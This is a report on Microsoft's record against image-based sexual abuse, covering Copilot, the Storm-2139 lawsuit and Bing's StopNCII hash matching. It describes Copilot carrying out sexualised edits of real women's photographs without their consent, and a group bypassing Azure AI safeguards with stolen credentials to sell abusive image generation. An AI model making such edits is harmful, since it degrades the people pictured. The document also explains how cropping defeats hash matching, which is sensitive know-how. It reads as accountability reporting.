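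Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, had already been trying to warn the company. In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board about Copilot Designer, which ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Jones said that the prompt "car accident" alone sometimes produced images that included a sexually objectified woman (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it was safer.

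The women in those pictures were apparently invented, so this was not image-based sexual abuse. Jones's account of how Microsoft handled his reports is more relevant. He said the company first sent him to OpenAI, and that after he published a letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he delete it. Microsoft replied that it appreciated his testing and had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels". Jones also told O'Brien that ChatGPT, which used the same OpenAI model, did not have many of these problems because OpenAI had added better safeguards. If so, Microsoft could have fixed much of the problem itself without waiting for a new model.

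### Storm-2139

In December 2024, three months after the pledge, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia. The following February it named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It alleged that the group used customers' stolen login credentials to get into Microsoft's AI services, including the Azure service that runs OpenAI's models, bypassed the safeguards, and sold access to others. Buyers used that access to make sexual images of celebrities and other people without their consent.

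Microsoft said it discovered the intrusion in July 2024, so the abuse began before the pledge. It also said it had cut off the group's access and strengthened its defences. A break-in by criminals does not show that Microsoft neglected its testing, and suing them went beyond what it had promised.

The case shows a weakness in two of the layers. Suspending an account does little to punish an abuser who is using someone else's, and filters around a model offer no protection once an intruder bypasses them. The only protection left is then in the model itself, including any that comes from the developer removing material from the training data.

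### Sexualised edits in Copilot

The most troubling evidence since the pledge comes from people who see what Copilot's users ask for. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media, reports on internal documents about at least hundreds of contractors who rate edited pictures. A contractor sees the user's request, the photograph and two edits by Copilot, and chooses the better edit. TechSpot's *Report finds that Microsoft Copilot's human reviewers can see users' uploaded photos* (2026) lists the criteria, which do not include consent: whether Copilot carried out the request, left the rest of the picture alone, avoided visible defects and made a good image overall.

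Many of the requests were sexual, with users asking Copilot to shorten a real woman's skirt, enlarge a woman's breasts or put people into sexual positions. One contractor told Cox that faces were "always uncensored" and that many prompts were "dubiously consensual". Another reported a request that seemed intended to produce a lewd picture of a group of young girls. According to Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026), a contractor who came across eight upskirt photographs asked superiors for a way to flag unsafe content in the task.

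Microsoft told 404 Media that it uses customer data as its terms allow, "including to improve our products and enforce our code of conduct". In that statement, Microsoft addressed privacy but did not explain why Copilot edited these pictures or whether the company checked that the people in them had agreed.

Most of the edits described would probably fall outside the usual meaning of "intimate imagery", which requires nudity or sexual conduct. A woman whose skirt Copilot has shortened is still clothed, so the Take It Down Act would probably not help her, and a filter that detects nudity might let the picture through. Yet she could reasonably feel degraded if a colleague made the picture and passed it around. The White House used the broader phrase "image-based sexual abuse", and on a plain reading, a sexualised picture of a real woman made without her consent is a central example of what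 the pledge was meant to address. Microsoft could still argue that it promised only to prevent intimate images, because the White House did not say exactly which images the pledge covered.

The upskirt photographs are a clearer case. People usually take such pictures without the subject's knowledge, so they may well have been abusive before anyone uploaded them. Microsoft scans uploads for known CSAM, which would not catch a new picture of an adult.

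The report doesn't establish how often Copilot does this. Copilot may have refused many requests that contractors never saw. Some people pictured may have uploaded their own photographs or agreed to the edits, and some subjects were fictional, such as the comic-book character She-Hulk. The accounts don't include any nude edits of real people. But contractors were judging which picture had "the appropriate bust size", so Copilot evidently made at least some sexualised edits.

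The rating system may be the bigger problem. Cox reports that the contractors' job is to judge quality, not to flag offensive material. If Microsoft uses their choices to train Copilot, it could be rewarding the model for sexualising women more convincingly, and that feedback loop would work against the one Microsoft promised. Microsoft may use the ratings only to compare models. It denies in its data summaries that it trained MAI-Image on users' data, and the documents as reported don't identify the models behind the edits. But even if it only compares models, Microsoft has hundreds of people looking at possible failures of its safeguards and doesn't ask them to report any.

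Outsiders could measure what Copilot refuses by submitting a fixed set of editing requests with photographs of consenting adults and counting how many it carries out. US law on child sexual abuse material would not prevent this, but Microsoft's terms might, because the company suspends users who try to get around its safeguards and could mistake an honest tester for an abuser.

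## Finding and removing known images in Bing

Bing's pilot with StopNCII.org, which the White House listed beside the pledges, addresses pictures that are already online, where a search for the victim's name may bring them up. Safeguards on Copilot can't help in those cases. SWGfL, the UK charity that runs StopNCII.org, announced in *Microsoft Bing Becomes First Search Engine to Partner with StopNCII.org* that Bing had joined the service.

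### From the victim's device to Bing's index

The person in the picture starts the process. According to the service's home page, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, she must be an adult, must have been one when the picture was taken, and must still have a copy. She selects the image, and software on her device computes its hash, or fingerprint. Only the hash leaves the device. *How StopNCII.org Works* explains that she receives a case number and chooses or notes a PIN, which she can later use to check or withdraw the case.

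StopNCII.org adds the hash to a bank that it shares with partner companies. Bing compares the hashes in the bank with those of images in its index and looks for pairs close enough to be the same picture. According to SWGfL, the partner then checks the match and removes the picture if it breaks the partner's own policy. Bing does this by delisting the picture, which removes it from Bing's image results but not from the website that hosts it.

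The service hashes photographs with Meta's PDQ and Microsoft's PhotoDNA, and videos with MD5, according to StopNCII.org's *FAQ*. PDQ and PhotoDNA are perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when a picture is slightly altered. MD5 matches only exact copies of a file, so it misses a video that has been trimmed or recompressed. SWGfL also suggests hashing a few screenshots along with the video, because the video's hash doesn't cover the thumbnail that usually accompanies it.

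Bing probably uses PhotoDNA, since Microsoft gave StopNCII.org a version of it and already uses it to scan Bing's index for CSAM. Microsoft has not confirmed this or published the threshold at which Bing treats two pictures as the same. Each company sets its own threshold, according to the Tech Coalition's *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM*, so there is no standard one to assume.

### A worked example with 256 bits

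PDQ is easier to illustrate because its details are public. It reduces a picture to a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that describe its broad patterns of light and dark. Each number above the median becomes a 1 and the rest become 0s, which gives 256 bits. To compare two pictures, a computer counts the positions where their bits differ. PDQ's developers recommend treating a difference of 30 bits or fewer as a match, according to *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, a test by researchers at the Australian Federal Police and Monash University (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019).

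Suppose a woman hashes a private photograph, and her former partner posts a copy on a website that saves it in a different format. The copy's hash differs from the original's in two of 256 bits, well below the threshold of 30, so the copy matches.

Now suppose a stranger uses a nudify tool to make a new fake of the same woman. PDQ compares patterns of light and dark, not faces. Each bit of the new hash has about an even chance of agreeing with the old one, so about 128 bits differ, too many for a match. She would have to find the new fake and hash it separately. A fake made by altering the photograph she hashed could differ by fewer bits.

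False matches are rare because the PDQ hashes of unrelated pictures usually differ by far more than the 30-bit threshold. In *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2023) made about 50 million comparisons between randomly chosen pictures from Flickr. The PDQ hashes differed by 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 8, which puts the threshold roughly 12 standard deviations below the average. The closest pair differed by only 10 bits and would count as a match. That may not have been an error, because the researchers had removed only exact duplicate files and the pair could have been two versions of one photograph.

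Missed copies are the more serious problem. Dalins and colleagues altered 225,887 abuse images from police investigations and compared each altered copy with its original:

| Change to the picture | Typical difference, out of 256 bits | Match at 30 or fewer? |
|---|---|---|
| New file format | 0 or 2 | Almost always (99.96%) |
| Shrunk to 256 pixels on the longer side | Below 30 | Almost always |
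| Line of text added | Mostly under 10 | Usually |
| Large opaque logo added | Around 30 | Slightly less than half the time |
| Less than 5% cropped away | Above 30 | Usually not |
| About 20% cropped away | Close to that of unrelated pictures | No |

Matching therefore works well on changes that websites make automatically, including small search engine previews. It works badly on cropping, which takes a few seconds on a phone and is done for many innocent reasons. SWGfL acknowledges that cropping or adding a filter can prevent a match and tells users to hash the edited version as well.

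PhotoDNA may behave differently. Its hash is 1,152 bits long, and McKeown and Buchanan left it out because Microsoft controls access to it. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) tested PhotoDNA and PDQ against deliberate tampering in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. They judged both fairly robust overall but found PhotoDNA much easier to evade.

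### Why hashes need checking

StopNCII.org never sees the picture, so it can't tell whether a hash came from an intimate image. Its rules require users to be the person in the image, but it can't verify this. Someone could hash an embarrassing but lawful photograph of a politician, and a search engine that blocked every image matching a hash would then hide it.

In its *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026), Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, treats a hash as "verified" only if someone had determined that the image was intimate image abuse by the time the hash entered the database. StopNCII.org's hashes can't meet that test when victims submit them. Under the draft, the first time an unverified hash matches a picture, the search company should review the picture. It may then act on further matches automatically if it has enough confidence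 in the system. If a reviewer finds that the hash belongs to a harmless picture, the company should try to have the hash removed from the database.

Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) recommends more human review where a company uses unverified hashes or sets its threshold loosely to catch more copies. It also acknowledges that review can delay removal while people continue to see the picture.

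Review solves only part of the problem because a moderator can see that a picture is a nude but usually can't tell whether the woman in it submitted the hash or agreed to publication. A rival could hash an adult performer's professional photographs, which would look just like the pictures the service exists to remove. An appeal process therefore matters as much as the first check.

Microsoft says it uses "validated" StopNCII.org hashes on the services it added in 2026, but it has not explained who validates them or how. "Validated" most likely means that someone checks the image when a hash first matches, as in Ofcom's draft, because reviewers have no image to look at before then.

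### Whether a hash can reveal the picture

Victims who use the service have to trust that nobody can turn a hash back into their photograph. Microsoft's *Digital Safety Content Report* describes the PhotoDNA hash as "not reversible", but researchers disagree about how far this is true.

In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on 1,000 celebrity portraits paired with their hashes. Training took about 86 hours on a graphics card from 2015. Given a new hash, the generator drew a face that often had roughly the right hair, face shape and background. Of the four hashing systems they tested, they thought PhotoDNA gave the best reconstructions. Their main concern was Take It Down, NCMEC's service for people pictured when under 18, which uses PDQ and is unrelated to the Act of the same name.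 The researchers advised people to think carefully before submitting hashes of pictures that might never appear online.

Madden and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion. The celebrity portraits they reconstructed from PhotoDNA hashes somewhat resembled the originals, but not enough for anyone to recognise the person. The method failed on a more varied set of pictures.

The two results are closer than they first appear. Both teams recovered recognisable shapes from PhotoDNA hashes of celebrity portraits, which all have a face in the middle. Hawkes and colleagues tested only portraits of this kind, and they measured success partly by how many hash bits the reconstruction shared with the original. For PDQ hashes, scored with PDQ, the average was 54.8%, slightly more than the 50% or so that unrelated pictures share. For PhotoDNA it was 61.3%. Neither team tested intimate photographs,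 which vary much more than portraits do.

So calling these hashes "not reversible" is too strong, particularly for PhotoDNA, but nobody in these studies recovered a usable copy of a private picture. A better generator might recover more. Hawkes and colleagues propose a cryptographic method, private set intersection, that would let a company learn only which hashes match its own pictures. Until services adopt something like it, companies should guard these hashes almost as carefully as photographs. The protection is probably worth the small risk for a woman whose pictures are already circulating, but the choice is harder for someone who only fears that their pictures might circulate.

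### What Microsoft has reported

Microsoft gave StopNCII.org the new version of PhotoDNA in March 2024 and announced the Bing pilot on 5 September. Microsoft's *An update on our approach to tackling intimate image abuse* reported that the company had "taken action on 268,899 images up to the end of August". Microsoft said it started the work partly because victims and experts had told it that user reports alone might not be enough.

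That number is large for a pilot but hard to interpret. Microsoft didn't give a start date at the time, so nobody could work out a monthly rate. In 2026 it said the pilot began in September 2024, but that can't be right if Bing had already acted on these images by August. One hash can match hundreds of copies of the same photograph, so the number of people helped could be far smaller. Microsoft also didn't say how many matches were wrong.

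Microsoft does not appear to have published a match count since. Its safety report for 2025 mentions the partnership but gives no results from it, and its May 2026 announcement gives none either. The omission is odd because Microsoft publishes such a figure for material involving children. In 2025 it acted on 645,118 pieces of apparent CSAM in Bing, 99.38% of which it found through PhotoDNA scanning and other proactive measures. It should be able to produce the same figure for material involving adults.

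Microsoft does publish the number of individual removal requests concerning adults. Anyone can fill in a form with the address of the picture and of the page it appears on, and Microsoft then decides whether the picture breaks the rules. In 2025 the company received 1,086 such requests and acted on 723 (66.57%). It has not explained why it did not act on the other 363, some of which may have concerned pictures that were not intimate or that Microsoft could not find.

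The 723 requests came from people who had found a picture and asked Microsoft to remove it from Bing, OneDrive, Outlook, Skype or Xbox. The 268,899 images were ones that Bing found by matching, over an unknown number of months, so the gap between the two figures doesn't mean that removals collapsed. It does suggest why matching is useful, since a victim who had to report every copy by hand would never keep up.

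Many people probably need help despite the low number of requests. The Revenge Porn Helpline, which SWGfL also runs, reported 20,841 images for removal in 2025, up from 15,518 the year before, according to SWGfL's *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse*. Many victims may go to a helpline, or to Google, without thinking of Microsoft's form.

In May 2026 Microsoft extended matching to its consumer services, including Teams Free, OneDrive and Xbox. Microsoft hosts what people store or share there, so it can remove the image itself rather than just a link to it. It promised to automate removals "where appropriate", keep human review for reported cases and let users appeal.

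OneDrive will need particular care because a match there could be the victim's own copy. StopNCII.org requires a victim to have the picture when she hashes it, and she may well keep it in OneDrive. Microsoft has not said whether it scans private folders for these hashes or only shared files, nor how it would tell a victim from an abuser.

About a year after Bing, Google announced on 17 September 2025 that it would begin using StopNCII.org's hashes "over the next few months" (Hunt, 2025, *Developing a new partnership to combat non-consensual intimate imagery on Search*). Microsoft deserves credit for going first, but a picture that Bing has delisted can still turn up in Google. Far more people use Google, so its decision may help more victims than Bing's.

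### What matching cannot reach

Matching can't find a picture that nobody has hashed. Some victims don't know a picture exists, and others know but have no copy, for instance because someone filmed them secretly. SWGfL accepts screenshots, which helps once the picture is online, but a screenshot of a video call won't stop a blackmailer from posting the recording.

Hash matching is less effective against deepfakes. A woman who sent a partner a nude photograph can hash it before he posts it, but she can't hash a fake until she finds a copy. By then, other people have probably seen it, and its maker can produce another in seconds. StopNCII.org accepts hashes of fakes, which can stop a particular fake from spreading but don't prevent new ones.

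Delisting also leaves the picture on the original site, where anyone with the address can still open it, save it or post it elsewhere. SWGfL acknowledges that its service covers only the companies that take part and doesn't work on encrypted messages.

Image hashes also can't identify the tools that make new fakes. A search engine could delist nudify sites, which might prevent more harm than removing their images one by one. In their 2025 review for Thorn, Portnoff and Simpson called search an untapped "chokepoint". They found that search engines were not consistently removing nudify tools from their results, and urged them to remove tutorials too. The finding rests partly on what companies told Thorn and doesn't name Bing, so it is weak evidence about Microsoft.

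Microsoft welcomed the European Union's work on nudify apps in its May 2026 announcement. In its announcements about Bing, it describes removing pictures and demoting low-quality content, but not delisting the sites where people make the pictures. Microsoft could narrow this gap without new technology, since it already blocks whole sites from Bing when credible sources identify them as carrying CSAM.

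GitHub can't use image hashes to enforce its 2024 ban on tools for making synthetic NCII, because enforcement requires examining code and descriptions. Microsoft's safety report excludes GitHub, so the report's removal figures don't measure how well the ban works.

### What the law now requires

In the United States, Bing's matching still appears to be voluntary. The Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal duty took effect in May 2026, but it was written mainly for platforms where users post content. That could include some Microsoft services that host users' content, but probably not Bing's search results, since Bing mainly links to other people's sites. Even where the duty applies, it starts with a victim's request, whereas StopNCII.org matching is meant to find copies the victim hasn't seen.

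Britain has gone further. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) announced in May that the regulator would recommend that certain companies use hash matching, with a database at least as good as StopNCII.org's. The measures took effect on 30 September. Ofcom's draft for search services applies to each "large general search service" and covers any picture or video that UK users can come across through its results. The draft doesn't name any company, but Bing is a general search engine, so the measure applies to Bing if it meets Ofcom's definition of "large".

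Under Ofcom's draft, a search engine within scope should check the pictures already in its results within a reasonable time, and new ones as soon as practicable. At least every six months, it should also review whether its threshold strikes the right balance between missed copies and false matches, and keep a written record of its reasons. If Bing is covered, Microsoft should therefore have a record that answers many of the questions about its threshold, but the draft does not require Microsoft to publish it.

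Even Britain only recommends hash matching, but platforms there have a binding legal duty to curb the images. Ofcom (2026) warned in September that online platforms without hash matching must prove that they curb the images by other, equally effective means, or risk fines of up to 10% of their global annual revenue. If the same approach applies to Bing, Microsoft could not drop StopNCII.org matching in Britain without an equally effective replacement. The British rules would not stop it from doing so elsewhere.

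Ofcom's enforcement has so far focused on services other than search engines. By late October, it had contacted 25 services it considered high-risk and opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). The programme focuses on adult sites and instant messaging, and it cites the legal duties of services where users share content with each other, not those of search engines.
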